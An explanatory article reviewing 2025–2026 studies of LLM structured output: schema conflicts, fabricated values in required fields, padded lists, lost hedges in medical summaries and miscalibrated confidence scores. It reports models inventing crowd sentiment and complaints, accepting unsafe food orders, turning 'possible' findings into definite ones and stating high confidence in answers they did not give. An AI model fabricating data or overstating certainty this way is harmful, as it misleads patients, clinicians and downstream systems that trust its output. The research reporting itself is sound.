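A schema can include a written description of each field, as OpenAI's weather example does for the temperature value. Constrained decoding doesn't enforce these descriptions, but the model receives them as input. *Your Prompt Is Not the Only Prompt* (Lin, 2026) measures how much influence they have.

Lin had models sort 48 short workplace messages into four categories by the structure of their argument, such as a conclusion followed by a reason. The categories had invented names like "tomil" and "varek", so a model could not guess their meaning. Lin put the same definitions either in the system prompt, which holds the developer's standing instructions, or in the schema. He tested six models from OpenAI and Anthropic, four of them at two reasoning settings. GPT-4.1 scored 89.6% with the definitions in the system prompt and 77.1% with them in the schema.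 GPT-5.4 without reasoning had a similar gap. For each of the other eight configurations, the two scores were within two points of each other.

Lin then kept the correct definitions in the system prompt and put swapped definitions in the schema. GPT-5.5 without reasoning fell from 100% to 73.3%. Claude Haiku 4.5 fell from 52.5% to 7.1%. Guessing would give 25%, so the model must often have been following the swapped definitions. GPT-5.4 was unaffected, and Claude Opus 4.8 lost five to seven points.

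A conflict like this can cause a true misreading. Suppose a team changes its priority scale so that 1 means most urgent, and updates the prompt and the receiving program but not the schema, which still says 5 is most urgent. If the model follows the schema, it marks an emergency as 5, and the receiving program puts it at the bottom of the list. Any schema check will accept the value, which is correct under the definition the model used.

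How often this happens in practice is unknown. Lin swapped all four definitions at once and did not test milder conflicts, such as one outdated description. The test used 48 messages, so each one accounts for about two percentage points. Additional tests with several fields showed no reliable effect of placement.

Lin got the largest improvement by changing the schema's structure. Adding a required reasoning field before the category field raised accuracy by 15 to 24 points in each of the five configurations that had room to improve. One of these, Claude Sonnet 4.6 with its reasoning mode already on, went from 81.7% to 99.2%.

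### Three hundred restaurant orders

Some benchmarks of structured output focus on the software that enforces the structure. *JSONSchemaBench* (Geng et al., 2025) compares constrained-decoding systems on JSON Schema test suites and structured-output tasks. *When JSON Is Not Enough* (Li, 2026) introduces OrderBench, a test of what can still go wrong once the structure is valid.

OrderBench has 300 restaurant orders and a menu of seven items. The orders fall into ten equal groups, including simple orders, orders with something left out, allergy conflicts and requests for things that aren't on the menu. For each order, the model must produce a JSON object that lists the items and any dietary constraints, and marks the order as accepted, in need of clarification or rejected for safety. Li wrote the orders from templates and used fixed rules, not a model, to work out the correct objects.

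Four open models processed every order twice, once with a prompt that contained the schema and asked for JSON, and once with the service that ran the models also enforcing the schema. Li counted an output as semantically correct only if its status, items and constraints all matched the reference exactly. An output was unsafe if it accepted an order despite an allergy, a dietary conflict or an unavailable item or option. The table gives the result without enforcement, then with it.

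| Model | Schema-valid | Semantically correct | Unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS 120B | 100% → 100% | 83.0% → 81.3% | 0.3% → 0% |
| Qwen3 30B | 100% → 100% | 31.3% → 30.7% | 15.0% → 14.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 68.7% → 100% | 31.7% → 36.0% | 13.3% → 8.3% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 91.7% → 100% | 0% → 2.0% | 45.0% → 41.7% |

With enforcement, all four models scored perfectly on validity, but one was right about four times in five and another almost never. Enforcement did not significantly change semantic correctness for GPT-OSS, Qwen3 or Llama. Gemma's improvement was statistically significant but amounted to six correct orders out of 300. Enforcement also significantly reduced unsafe outputs from Llama and Gemma, though Gemma still accepted 125 orders that it should have refused or queried.

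One customer asked for "Two vegan bowls, only one with avocado." The correct object has two entries, one bowl with avocado and one without. Qwen3 wrote one entry with a quantity of 2 and avocado added, which puts avocado on both bowls. The quantity is a whole number, as the schema requires, but the schema has no rule for checking it against the customer's request. In other cases, Qwen3 accepted an order for fries with cheese sauce from a customer who had asked for no dairy, and Gemma accepted an order for satay noodles for someone with a peanut allergy.

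These are upstream errors, but schema validation matters here because people may take it for a check on the order itself.

A tighter schema would catch some of the errors. Qwen3 also accepted an order for a burger with pineapple, which wasn't on the menu, and a field that allowed only listed extras would have blocked the word. But the model should have asked the customer, and blocking "pineapple" doesn't make it do that. It could choose another extra from the list instead.

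The strict scoring makes the best model, GPT-OSS, look worse than it was. With enforcement, it failed on 56 of the 300 orders but chose the wrong status for only four. Of the 56 failures, 19 were dietary conflicts, so in at least 15 of those the model correctly declined to accept the order but made a mistake elsewhere in the object, such as in the list of constraints. A kitchen would not have cooked the wrong meal in those cases. The unsafe rate is a better measure of harm, and for GPT-OSS it was close to zero in both modes.

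Li warns against reading the rates as estimates for real restaurants. The orders are artificial, each is a single message, and the test used one prompt and one provider. All four models are also well behind today's best, which would probably get many more orders right. But better models would not make the schema check more informative, since Gemma passed it as often as GPT-OSS.

### Queries that run and still give the wrong verdict

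Stronger models show the same gap when they write database queries. A database rejects any query that breaks the grammar of SQL, the usual language for such queries. *CLAIMDB* (Theologitis, Dammu and colleagues, 2026) gave 30 models factual claims to check against databases averaging 4.6 million records, too many for a model to read. The models had to write queries and then decide whether the data supported the claim, contradicted it or did not contain enough information.

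GPT-5 mini and Claude Haiku 4.5 were the two most accurate models. Their queries ran successfully 93% and 99% of the time, but 17% and 19% of their verdicts were wrong. Failed queries were equally common among right and wrong verdicts, so Theologitis and colleagues attribute the errors to how the models reasoned about the data. For example, a query that averages the wrong column runs without an error and returns a number.

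Both models sometimes gave a verdict on claims that the data could not settle, although "not enough info" was one of the three permitted answers. GPT-5 mini labelled 78% of these claims correctly, and Claude Haiku 4.5 labelled 68% correctly.

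## What does a model do when a required field has no true answer?

The models in the CLAIMDB test could answer "not enough info", though they sometimes failed to. Many forms have no such option. For example, a support team might require a mood for every customer, allow only "calm", "frustrated" and "angry", and then give the model a ticket for a phone call that nobody transcribed.

Usman's *PhantomFill* (2026) provides the most direct evidence on what models put in a required field that has no true answer. Usman is an independent researcher working alone, and some of the paper's conclusions go further than its data. But the main experiment is simple, and the effect is very large for one model.

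### Twelve thousand likes and no replies

Usman generated forty social-media posts on subjects such as health, city policy and parenting. Each post came with engagement counts, for example 12,400 likes and 870 replies, but without the text of any reply. Thirteen models then had to describe how people were reacting. The input can't answer that, so any definite statement about the crowd's opinion counted as fabrication. The post and the question stayed the same, and only the format of the answer changed:

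1. In prose, the model wrote two to four sentences.
2. In JSON with an escape value, closed-list fields accepted "insufficient_evidence", and text fields and lists accepted null.
3. In JSON with required fields only, the model had to pick a sentiment from a fixed list, name a minimum number of themes and give a representative reaction.

A program scored the JSON by checking whether the fields held definite values, and another language model scored the prose. The table shows how often each model fabricated.

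| Model | Prose | JSON with escape value | JSON with required fields |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 2% | 0% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0% | 9% | 13% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 98% | 90% | 90% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 55% | 58% | 0% |
| Gemma 4 26B | 88% | 60% | 100% |
| Eight smaller open models | 65–100% | 92–100% | 100% |

When answering in prose, GPT-5.5 fabricated in 1 of 40 trials. With required fields, it fabricated in all 40, reporting for example that opinion was "mixed" and listing three themes from replies it had never received. Forty trials is a small sample, but chance can't explain a difference that large, though it could easily explain the difference between Opus's 9% and 13%.

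Usman concludes that the form itself causes hallucination. The results for GPT-5.5 fit that conclusion, as do, to a lesser extent, those for the small Gemma 4 e4B, whose fabrication rate rose from 65% in prose to 100% in JSON. The other eight open models already fabricated in 82% to 100% of trials in prose, so the form could add little. Sonnet fabricated slightly less often in JSON than in prose.

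Usman reached the four closed models through the command-line coding tools Codex and Claude Code, which may add instructions of their own. Usman argues that such instructions would make the measured change smaller, but does not test this. The instructions could just as well push a model towards returning the requested data.

### A mood in the list, a disclaimer in the text

A second experiment used twenty support tickets. Each gave details such as the priority, the length of the call and the number of earlier contacts, but the body said only "call audio not transcribed". GPT-5.5 behaved as before, with no fabrication in prose or with an escape value, and fabrication in every ticket with required fields. This time Usman also counted the fields separately:

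| Required field | Tickets in which GPT-5.5 invented a value |
|---|---|
| Customer's sentiment (closed list) | 20 of 20 |
| Main complaints (list with a minimum length) | 3 of 20 |
| Representative quote (text) | 0 of 20 |

GPT-5.5 wrote "no quote available" in the quote field, which it could do because a text field, unlike a closed-list field, has room for a disclaimer. Usman puts lists with a minimum length in the same group as closed lists, but GPT-5.5 invented complaints in only three tickets, presumably because each entry is text and can hold a disclaimer too.

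Some of what Usman counts as fabrication is a reasonable guess. GPT-5.5 called a customer "frustrated" when the ticket showed a high priority and three earlier contacts, and a human agent might well have guessed the same. But the field has no way to mark the value as a guess. This is fine if the receiving system treats the field as an estimate from whatever was known, but if it treats the field as a record of how the customer sounded, the company's report on customer mood will include guesses about people nobody heard.

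A truthful value can also cause errors. A person understands "no quote available", but a program that only checks whether the field is empty will count it as a quote, and one that displays customer comments may print it as the customer's own words. This is a misreading in the strict sense, because the value was true when it left the model.

Some developers ask the model for filler. *SO-Bench* (2025), a test of extracting data from images, has a prompt with rules for required fields that the model can't fill. Unless the schema supplies a default, the model should write "#" in a text field and choose the first value in a closed list. It may use null only where the schema permits it. Software built for this convention can treat "#" as a blank, but the first value in a list looks the same whether the model found it in the image or used it as filler.

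### When an instruction contradicts the schema

A developer who notices invented moods will probably add a line to the prompt. Usman tested this on six models, with ten trials each, using a system instruction that forbade inferring sentiment and told the model to say when there was no reaction data. In an earlier version of the task that asked for prose, the instruction cut fabrication from 39% to 4%. With required fields, it made no difference for four of the six models: GPT-5.5, Llama 3.1 8B and two sizes of Gemma 4. Phi-4, an open model from Microsoft, put null in every field, which cut its fabrication from 100% to 0%. Opus mostly refused with or without the instruction, so its results add little evidence about the instruction's effect.

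No model could follow both the instruction and the schema. Phi-4 followed the instruction and violated the schema, and the other four did the reverse. People have to decide which counts as correct. In *Padding to k*, a study of lists with a minimum length, Barali and Paudel (2026) side with the instruction because it concerns the document in hand, while developers write a schema once, before they have seen any documents. The danger is that someone tests the instruction in a chat window, sees it work, and has no reason to suspect that it stops working once the output must fit a schema.

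### Refusals that look like crashes

Haiku is at 0% in the first table because it refused in all 40 trials, each time explaining in prose why it could not honestly fill in the fields. Opus refused in 39 of 53. A person would consider these refusals the best answers in the experiment, but a program that expects JSON gets a parse error, just as it would if the model had written nonsense.

Opus's fabrication rate depends on whether those refusals are included. Opus refused in prose in 39 of 53 trials and fabricated in 7, which is 13% of all trials but half of the other 14. *EviBench* (2026), a test of product data with missing or conflicting evidence, calculates its hallucination rate only over schema-valid outputs and also reports the share of outputs that are valid. By that method, Opus's rate would be at least 50%, and Haiku would have no rate because it produced no valid outputs.

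When the schema had an escape value, Haiku used it in 17 trials and fabricated an answer in 23. A developer who added the escape value to stop the crashes would have replaced 40 visible failures with 17 honest records and 23 invented ones. Perhaps a form that allows no truthful answer is easier to recognise as a problem than one with an escape value, but Usman did not test any explanation.

On the support tickets, none of the three Claude models fabricated anything in any format. When fields were required, Haiku and Sonnet refused in prose every time, while Opus returned valid JSON of its own design, with a status of "insufficient_data" and a reason. Usman recommends training models to respond as Opus did. The receiving program still has to be able to handle that response, and a schema that forbids extra fields would reject it.

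Sonnet invented the mood of a crowd in 90% of trials but never invented a customer's words. Usman rightly concludes that behaviour on one kind of form doesn't carry over to another. But Usman also expects medical records, code review and incident reports to "behave identically" to the two subjects tested, and Sonnet's results are a good reason to doubt that.

Many programs respond to a refusal by sending the error back to the model and asking again, as Verma's did. Barali and Paudel tested this on models that had returned fewer list entries than the schema's minimum, sending each of these replies back once with the validation error. For Qwen3.5-9B, the share of these replies with more entries than the document supported rose from 10.0% before the retry to 69.0% after it. For Kimi K3, it rose from 14.0% to 78.3%. The error message repeated the minimum, so the models were following it. Usman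 did not test retries, so it is unclear whether Haiku would have kept refusing.

A milder form of refusal is to leave the field out. *HUGO-CS* (2026) used a language model to collect data from articles about cold spray, a way of coating surfaces with metal particles. When the model left out a field, either the information wasn't in the article or the model had missed it. The output looked the same in both cases, so the researchers initially flagged every affected article for people to label again.

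A model can refuse in prose only if the software allows it. In Usman's main experiment, the prompt asked for JSON but nothing enforced it. Constrained decoding would have prevented Haiku from writing its explanation. Usman tested enforcement only on open models, so the low figures for Haiku and Opus may not hold in systems that enforce a schema.

### Do models use an escape value?

Among the closed models in the table, GPT-5.5 always used the escape value, Opus nearly always did, Haiku did less than half the time, and Sonnet rarely did. Among the nine open models, Gemma 4 26B used it in 40% of trials, and its fabrication rate fell from 88% in prose to 60%, so Usman's claim that all nine ignored it is too strong.

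Usman then tested five open models under constrained decoding, with the escape values built into the enforced schema, so that the software always allowed them. All five still fabricated in 100% of trials. They never used an escape value for the crowd's sentiment, the themes or the representative reaction. They used one 12 times for a fourth field, the level of controversy. (The paper's text gives a total of 203 trials, but its table adds up to 200.)

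The data give only thin support for Usman's interpretation that the models noticed the option and declined to use it where using it would mean giving no answer. Nine of the 12 uses came from Qwen2.5 7B and the other three from Llama 3.1 8B, so three of the five models never used an escape value. Only the sentiment and controversy fields offered "insufficient_evidence", while the others offered null, so the comparison is between just two fields. A model also writes its fields in order, and once it has written "positive" for sentiment, matching themes and a matching reaction become more likely. A permitted escape value can still have a very low probability, which is enough to produce these counts without any decision to avoid it. Changing the order of the fields or the name of the escape value would help separate these explanations.

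Barali and Paudel provide the best check on the claim, although they used a different task. They gave eight open models 558 real documents, including emails, receipts and job advertisements, and asked for lists of things such as requests or skills. The schema sometimes set a minimum that the document couldn't meet. For example, one email contained one request, but the schema required at least three. Qwen3.5-9B returned the request, then a sentence that wasn't a request, and then "Thanks, Alan".

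The researchers preregistered the study, publishing their analysis plan before the full run. The first column of figures shows how often a model listed more entries than the document supported when the minimum was three or five. The second shows how often it listed anything when the minimum was one and the document contained nothing to list.

| Condition | Too many entries | Entries from a document with none |
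|---|---|---|
| No minimum | 34.5% | 34.9% |
| Minimum shown in the prompt | 55.4% | 42.3% |
| Minimum enforced while the model writes | 90.1% | 82.4% |
| Minimum enforced, with "N/A" allowed | 51.0% | 30.0% |

Open models do use an escape value, but far from reliably. The two smallest, Qwen3.5 0.8B and 2B, still padded 90% and 83% of their lists even when "N/A" was available, which agrees with Usman's result for the same two models. Usman's enforcement test also used older models, such as Llama 3.1 and Mistral 7B, while Barali and Paudel included newer and larger ones, and their prompt told the model to use "N/A" if the information was not available. Either difference could explain why they found more use of the escape value.

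Most of the padding was real text from the document. When the minimum was shown, nearly half of the extra entries occurred in the source, so a program that checks for invented text would miss them. In JSONSchemaBench, 7.7% of the 9,542 real-world schemas set a minimum of at least one entry for a list of text or objects, which an empty document can't meet. Minimums of two or more are rare.

Barali and Paudel also have better evidence than Usman that a model can register the problem and fill the form anyway. Qwen3.5-9B padded 81% to 83% of lists with its reasoning mode on, compared with 43% to 47% with it off. A search for typical phrases found mentions of the shortage in its written reasoning in almost nine out of ten padded cases. This doesn't show why it padded, though the obvious explanation is that it was following the schema.

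Telling a model how to decline can make it decline much more often, sometimes too often. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (2026) tested open models on questions with a scoring rule that stated how sure a model should be before it answered. Adding a line that gave the exact reply to use for declining raised the average share of declined questions from 20% to 91%. With that line in place, raising the stated threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 changed almost nothing, so the models mostly reacted to the named option and not to the rule about when to use it. The line also restricted the format of the reply, but a restriction alone made models decline less often, so the named option probably caused most of the increase. The models replied in text, and the effect may differ in JSON.

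Some models fill in optional fields even when they can't know the correct value. In *SilentProbe*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) gave models a search tool with twenty parameters for tasks that needed three. One parameter was a pagination cursor, a code that the server issues to mark a place in a list of results, so a model can't know it before the first search. Two models filled in a parameter of this kind in every call, and five others never did. Making a field optional would not be enough to stop those two models from filling it in.

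A model that declines to answer may still report this wrongly in another field. In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know II?* (2026), fourteen models had to give a confidence score after each reply and were instructed to report 0 if they had given no answer. The median model did so for only 36% of the questions it declined. When they didn't report 0, eleven of the fourteen mostly reported 1, and Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 5 mostly gave values such as 0.95. Those values may express confidence that declining was right, but a program that keeps only the number will record high confidence in an answer that the model did not give.

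### Why a test in prose may not predict this

Most public figures on guessing come from free-text tests. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* asks factual questions in fields such as law, health and software engineering, and lets a model decline without penalty. Its "hallucination rate" is the number of wrong answers divided by all responses that were not correct, including partial answers and refusals:

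```
rate = wrong / (wrong + partial + declined)
```

A rate of 50% therefore doesn't mean that half of all answers are wrong. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon answered 58% of the questions correctly and had a rate of 11%, so it was wrong on about 5% of all questions.

The rates differ greatly between current models. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) reports that in late October 2026 Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra both had rates of 50%, while Gemini 4 Carbon had 11% and Gemini 4 Argon had 4%. Three weeks later, Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) reported 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 55% for GPT-6.2 Sol. The rate can also vary with reasoning effort, as Carbon's is 11% at high effort and 4% at medium. LFM3-1.7B, a very small model, has a rate of only 8%, so a model can guess rarely without knowing much.

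The PhantomFill results suggest that Gemini 4 Argon's 4% is not a good reason to choose it for filling in forms. Of Usman's four closed models, GPT-5.5 had the second-lowest fabrication rate in prose but the highest with required fields, where it invented data every time. Haiku's rate fell from 55% in prose to 0% with required fields, so anyone choosing between the two by their prose scores would have picked the worse model for forms.

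The two kinds of test also differ in what the model has to recognize. A factual question tests whether a model can tell that its memory is unreliable. In PhantomFill, the gap is visible in the input, which gives a count of 870 replies but includes none of them. A model answering in prose can always write "I don't know", but in a closed-list field the nearest equivalent may be a value like "mixed", which means something else.

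The way a task is presented may also contribute. *Refusing the Impossible* (2026) gave 17 models impossible coding requests. They made something up in 64% of cases when the request looked like routine internal documentation, and about 21 percentage points less often when it was phrased as a question. A required field similarly implies that an answer exists. Another explanation, from Usman, is that companies train models to treat following a schema as a hard rule and admitting ignorance as a preference. Both explanations are plausible, but neither study examined how companies train their models.

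Usman also argues that training matters more than size, because Haiku and Opus mostly refused while Sonnet, which is between them in capability, did not. Three models are weak evidence, but a larger study of prose answers also supports the claim. *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?* (2026) asked 35 models about things their documents did not mention. Even at its best settings, Llama 3.1 fabricated answers 40% of the time at 8B, 50% at 70B and 27% at 405B, while GLM 4.5, the best model tested, did so about 1% of the time.

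Usman's claim that no existing benchmark measures honesty under pressure from a format was not quite right even in July. *ExtractBench* (2026), published in February, already counted a value as a hallucination if the correct entry was null, and a separate benchmark from July, also called *ExtractBench* (2026), gives credit for a correct null. But both benchmarks test only whether a model leaves a field blank when it is allowed to. Neither compares a model's answer in prose with its answer to the same question in a form that doesn't allow blanks, which is the comparison that revealed the problem in GPT-5.5.

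No published test seems to make this comparison for GPT-6.2, Claude Fable 5.2 or any Gemini model. Barali and Paudel tested no closed models. Usman has released the scoring code and the program that generates the posts and tickets, and says the benchmark takes minutes to run.

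## What happens to hedges and confidence scores on the way?

A text that gives an uncertain answer often marks the uncertainty with only a word or two, such as "possible" or "cannot exclude". A model that summarises the text for another system has to keep those words. The discharge note that mentioned possible pneumonia lost its first hedge at this step, and the next program could not detect this because nothing in a summary shows that a word is missing.

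### Possible pneumonia, rewritten

Du, Lu and Qu (2026), in *Possible or Definite?*, measured how often this happens with medical text. They took 1,200 documents from discharge summaries, radiology reports and pathology reports, and used a rule-based program to find 9,184 pairs of a cue and a target. In "possible pneumonia", the cue is "possible" and the target is "pneumonia". Each cue belongs to one of five levels:

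| Level | Typical cues | Pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Certainly absent | "no evidence of", "denies" | 3,233 |
| Probably present | "likely", "probable" | 2,147 |
| Possibly present | "may represent", "cannot exclude" | 2,631 |
| Undetermined | "unclear", "indeterminate" | 467 |
| Only something to check | "rule out", "workup for" | 706 |

Three models then wrote a summary of each document for the next clinician and a plain-language version for the patient. They did this once with a basic prompt and once with a longer one that told them not to turn hedged statements into definite ones. The table gives the results in that order.

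| Model | Task | Kept the original level | Made definite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Clinician summary | 43% → 63% | 42% → 25% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Patient version | 34% → 43% | 45% → 40% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Clinician summary | 46% → 63% | 38% → 24% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Patient version | 39% → 46% | 43% → 37% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | Clinician summary | 44% → 56% | 38% → 29% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | Patient version | 38% → 48% | 43% → 34% |

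With the basic prompt, every model kept the original level of certainty less than half the time and made about two in five pairs definite. The models rarely added doubt (about 2% or less). The longer prompt helped, more so for clinicians than for patients. It also banned new facts and asked for the original level of detail, so the improvement may not come only from the line about hedges.

These percentages cover only the findings the models mentioned. With the basic prompt, the models left out between 45% and 67% of the findings. A summary has to leave some things out, but omitting a doubtful finding can also mislead the next clinician.

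Over a third of the pairs are plain denials such as "no pneumonia", which express no doubt, so the result does not mean that two in five hedges become definite. Du and colleagues do not break the results down by level or explain how they assigned a level to the new wording. If they searched for the same cues, a patient version with "you do not have pneumonia" might count as a lost cue, since "do not have" isn't on their list for absence. Losing the "no" itself would be worse, and health record software has coded denied symptoms as present. The labels are also imperfect. Two of the researchers checked 891 pairs and judged 82% of them correct, and "possible" appears in the cue lists for two different levels.

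The models probably lose hedges despite being able to recognise them. When Du and colleagues asked Gemini 2.5 Flash directly for the level of 500 pairs, it got 78% right, and the labels are so noisy that even a perfect reader might not score much higher. Yet the same model kept fewer than half of the levels when it wrote summaries. A standard measure of similarity between source and output stayed between 82% and 86% throughout, so a developer who relied on it would have seen almost nothing wrong.

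### Most rewrites sound surer

In *From 'May' to 'Is'*, Belem, Wu and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.4 mini, rather than a cue list, compare the original and rewritten texts and judge whether one expressed more certainty. They did not tell the model which text was which. Its judgments matched the average human rating better than a typical individual rater's did, although the raters agreed only weakly with each other.

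Five models rewrote single sentences from research and radiology reports:

| Task | Rewrites that changed the certainty |
|---|---|
| Paraphrase a scientific finding | 38–64% |
| Report it in the style of *The New York Times* | 44–75% |
| Paraphrase a radiology sentence | 24–38% |
| Simplify it for a patient | 13–27% |

Most of the models raised the certainty 1.5 to 2 times as often as they lowered it. In one case, a radiologist named a chronic lung disease as a possible explanation for an unusual space behind the breastbone, and Qwen3 8B gave the disease as the explanation.

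News style accounts for some of the change in science texts, since journalists also tend to write more confidently than researchers. But the same judge found a change in certainty in only 24% of the human-written news versions. The comparison is rough because the journalists had not been asked to rewrite single sentences. Larger models did not consistently do better. Claude Opus 4.7 changed the certainty in 56% of its news versions and Haiku 4.5 in 75%, but GPT-5.4 did no better than the much smaller GPT-5.4 nano.

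For whole radiology reports, the rate was only 2% to 5%, far below what Du and colleagues found. Much of the gap may come from what each study counted. Belem and colleagues included every sentence they could match between the report and its rewrite, hedged or not, while Du and colleagues counted only findings with a cue. Rewording a whole report also gives less reason to cut hedges than shortening it does. The judge may also miss small shifts, and its verdicts on whole documents had no proper human validation. The low figure is still a good reason not to apply the 40% to every kind of medical rewriting.

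In radiology, when Claude Haiku 4.5 paraphrased its own output five times, the share of sentences that sounded more certain than the original rose from 20% to 40%. This is an early form of confidence laundering, in which claims can come to sound more certain as they pass along a chain of agents. With scientific findings, most of the change came in the first rewrite.

Belem and colleagues also tried instructing the models to preserve the meaning, invent nothing and keep the same level of certainty. With all three instructions, the share of paraphrases that changed the certainty fell from 51% to 40%, and the share of news versions that did so fell from 64% to 42%. The models now lowered certainty about as often as they raised it, so the instructions mostly balanced the errors. That may be good enough for someone averaging over thousands of reports, but an individual patient's report can still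 change from "probable" to "possible".

### Keeping the hedge and losing the condition

A summary can also keep every hedge and still claim too much. In *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, Peters and Chin-Yee (2025) compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the original papers or abstracts. They counted a conclusion as broad if it dropped a quantity or a limit on who it applied to, changed a result from past to present tense, or turned a finding into a recommendation.

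One original text concluded that the diabetes drug dulaglutide, at two specific weekly doses, controlled blood sugar better than a placebo over 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes. Llama 3.3 summarised this as "an effective and safe treatment option" for that group. The summary left out the doses, the placebo and the 26 weeks, and added a claim about safety that was not in the original conclusion. Many of the broadened claims still contained "suggests" or "may", so a check for missing hedges would not have caught them.

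Of the 100 medical abstracts, 20 had a broad conclusion. With a simple prompt, the share of summaries with a broad conclusion was 40% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 46% for DeepSeek, 65% for ChatGPT-4o and 89% for Llama 3.3. Peters and Chin-Yee describe Llama's summaries as 39 times more likely to be broad, but that figure is an odds ratio. Llama's share was about four and a half times that of the abstracts. None of the Claude models' summaries differed significantly from the originals.

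Telling the models not to introduce any inaccuracies roughly doubled the odds of a broad conclusion. DeepSeek's rate of broad conclusions rose from 46% to 87%, though Claude 3.5 Sonnet's fell from 31% to 24%. Nobody knows why the instruction backfired. The scoring is strict, since changing "was associated" to "is associated" counts as broadening, and all these models are now old. But experts who summarised the same medical articles for a journal's digest did not broaden the conclusions significantly, so the models' result isn't just a normal effect of summarising.

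Developers often set a model to choose the most likely token every time, hoping for more faithful output. In Peters and Chin-Yee's tests, this setting reduced the odds of a broad conclusion by 76%. In Belem and colleagues' tests, it made changes in certainty more common, and most of those changes were increases. The studies used different models and measured different things, but together they give no reason to treat the setting as a general fix.

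Some caution is lost before any model is involved. For *Will AI be overconfident about academic research findings when reliant on abstracts?*, Thelwall (2026) had GPT-OSS 120B rate the strength of claims in different parts of research papers. Outside the social sciences and humanities, abstracts tended to make stronger claims than the discussion sections of the same papers. A model that has only the abstract can therefore overstate what the researchers found even if it reproduces the abstract perfectly.

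### What a score of 0.9 should mean

Numbers seem to avoid these problems. A program can't do much with "possible", but it can compare 0.6 with a threshold, and a number is easy to copy between systems unchanged.

The number is useful as a probability only if it is calibrated, meaning that the stated confidence matches the share of answers that turn out right:

```
share of correct answers among those with score q = q
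```

If a model is calibrated, nine in ten of the answers it scores at 0.9 should be correct. It can still be wrong often, as long as its scores are correspondingly low.

Developers can get a confidence score from the probabilities that the model gives to its tokens. On a multiple-choice question, they can compare its probabilities for A, B, C and D. Ordinary text is harder, because the model splits the probability of one answer among wordings such as "30 °C", "about 30" and "thirty degrees". A low probability may only mean that the model could have worded the answer differently.

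Constrained decoding can also distort these scores. In the clinic that sorts messages by urgency, the software gave "Not urgent" a 90% chance, although "Very urgent" was ten times as likely under the model's own probabilities. If the software reports probabilities calculated after tokens are blocked, the next program receives "Not urgent" with a score of 0.9.

The other common method is to ask the model to write a number next to its answer, such as `"confidence": 0.9`. This works with any model, including commercial ones whose token probabilities customers can't see. But the model generates this number the same way as the rest of its output, so it may not match the token probabilities.

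*Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs* (Terranova, Birch and Ross, 2026) compared these methods on 23 versions of open models in seven languages. On multiple-choice questions, token probabilities had the best calibration. Agreement between ten repeated answers was second, hedges converted to numbers were third, and written percentages were last. When some of the models had to answer without a list of options, the average gap between confidence and accuracy was 54 percentage points for token probabilities and 49 for hedges, so neither was much use. The largest model tested had 32 billion parameters, and the best current models may do much better.

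Asking a model for a number can remove doubt that it would have expressed in words. *Different Facets of Verbalised Overconfidence* (2026) tested one model on cases where it should have been uncertain. The model wrongly expressed certainty in 14% of them when it answered in words, and in 80% when it had to pick a number on a scale where 5, the maximum, meant certain. This is only one model, but the result is a reason to test a new confidence field before relying on it instead of a hedge.

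Models also use only part of the scale. In *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026), stated confidence averaged 88%, and chat models without a reasoning mode gave a multiple of five 91% of the time. Many records may therefore have a score of exactly 0.9, so a program that accepts "0.9 or more" could accept far more records than one that accepts "more than 0.9".

### Six hundred records at 0.9

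Suppose an insurer's program receives 600 records, each with a confidence score of 0.9, and accepts them all automatically. A person could check a record for €2 and would find any error. An error that gets through costs €15 to correct later.

| | 0.9 means 90% right | 0.9 means 75% right |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong records accepted | 60 | 150 |
| Cost of correcting them later | €900 | €2,250 |
| Cost of checking all 600 first | €1,200 | €1,200 |

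If the score is calibrated, accepting the records is cheaper than checking them. If only 75% of them are right, the program still follows its rule correctly, but the insurer lets through 90 more errors than it planned for and pays nearly twice what checking everything would have cost.

Who is at fault depends on what the score was meant to be. If the upstream system offered 0.9 as a probability, that system produced a wrong score. If it offered the score only for ranking records from most to least reliable, the insurer misread it. A team can also cause the error by replacing the model and keeping the old threshold. The field still has the same name and range, but 0.9 no longer means the same thing.

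Good calibration on average can also hide a problem. Suppose 500 of the records come from typed forms and 490 of those are right, while 100 come from handwriting and only 50 of those are right. In total, 540 of the 600 are right, or 90%, but an automatic rule would accept the handwritten records even though half of them are wrong.

### The same score from another model

ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *ConfidenceBench*, had 15 models answer 200 private multiple-choice questions and state a probability for each answer, all in JSON. Some questions were unanswerable without having been there, such as the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a given day.

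They scored the models with the Brier score. For each answer this takes the gap between the stated probability and the outcome, which is 1 for right and 0 for wrong, and squares it. The score is the average over all answers:

```
Brier score = average of (stated probability − outcome)²
```

An answer given with 0.9 confidence adds 0.01 to the total if it is right and 0.81 if it is wrong, so the scoring heavily penalizes confident mistakes. Guessing among four options and always stating 25% confidence gives an average of 0.1875. Five of the 15 models did worse than that.

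Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro had the best Brier score, 0.103. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, one of the newest models in the test, had the worst, 0.367. The Brier score depends on accuracy as well as calibration, but the stated probabilities show a clear difference in calibration. Opus was right more often than its stated probabilities implied on all four types of question. Flash-Lite gave nearly all its answers a probability either near 25% or between 80% and 100%, and was badly overconfident on spatial puzzles and on recalling exact words from books. If a receiver accepts every answer with a stated probability above 80%, it will reject some of Opus's correct answers and accept many of Flash-Lite's wrong ones.

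Some of the newest models give much more accurate confidence scores, at least on some tasks. *Frontier vision-language models have overtaken young adults at detecting AI-generated portraits* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol's average confidence was within 0.1 percentage points of its accuracy. On the same task, Llama 4 Maverick's stated confidence was 87.5%, but its accuracy was 58.3%.

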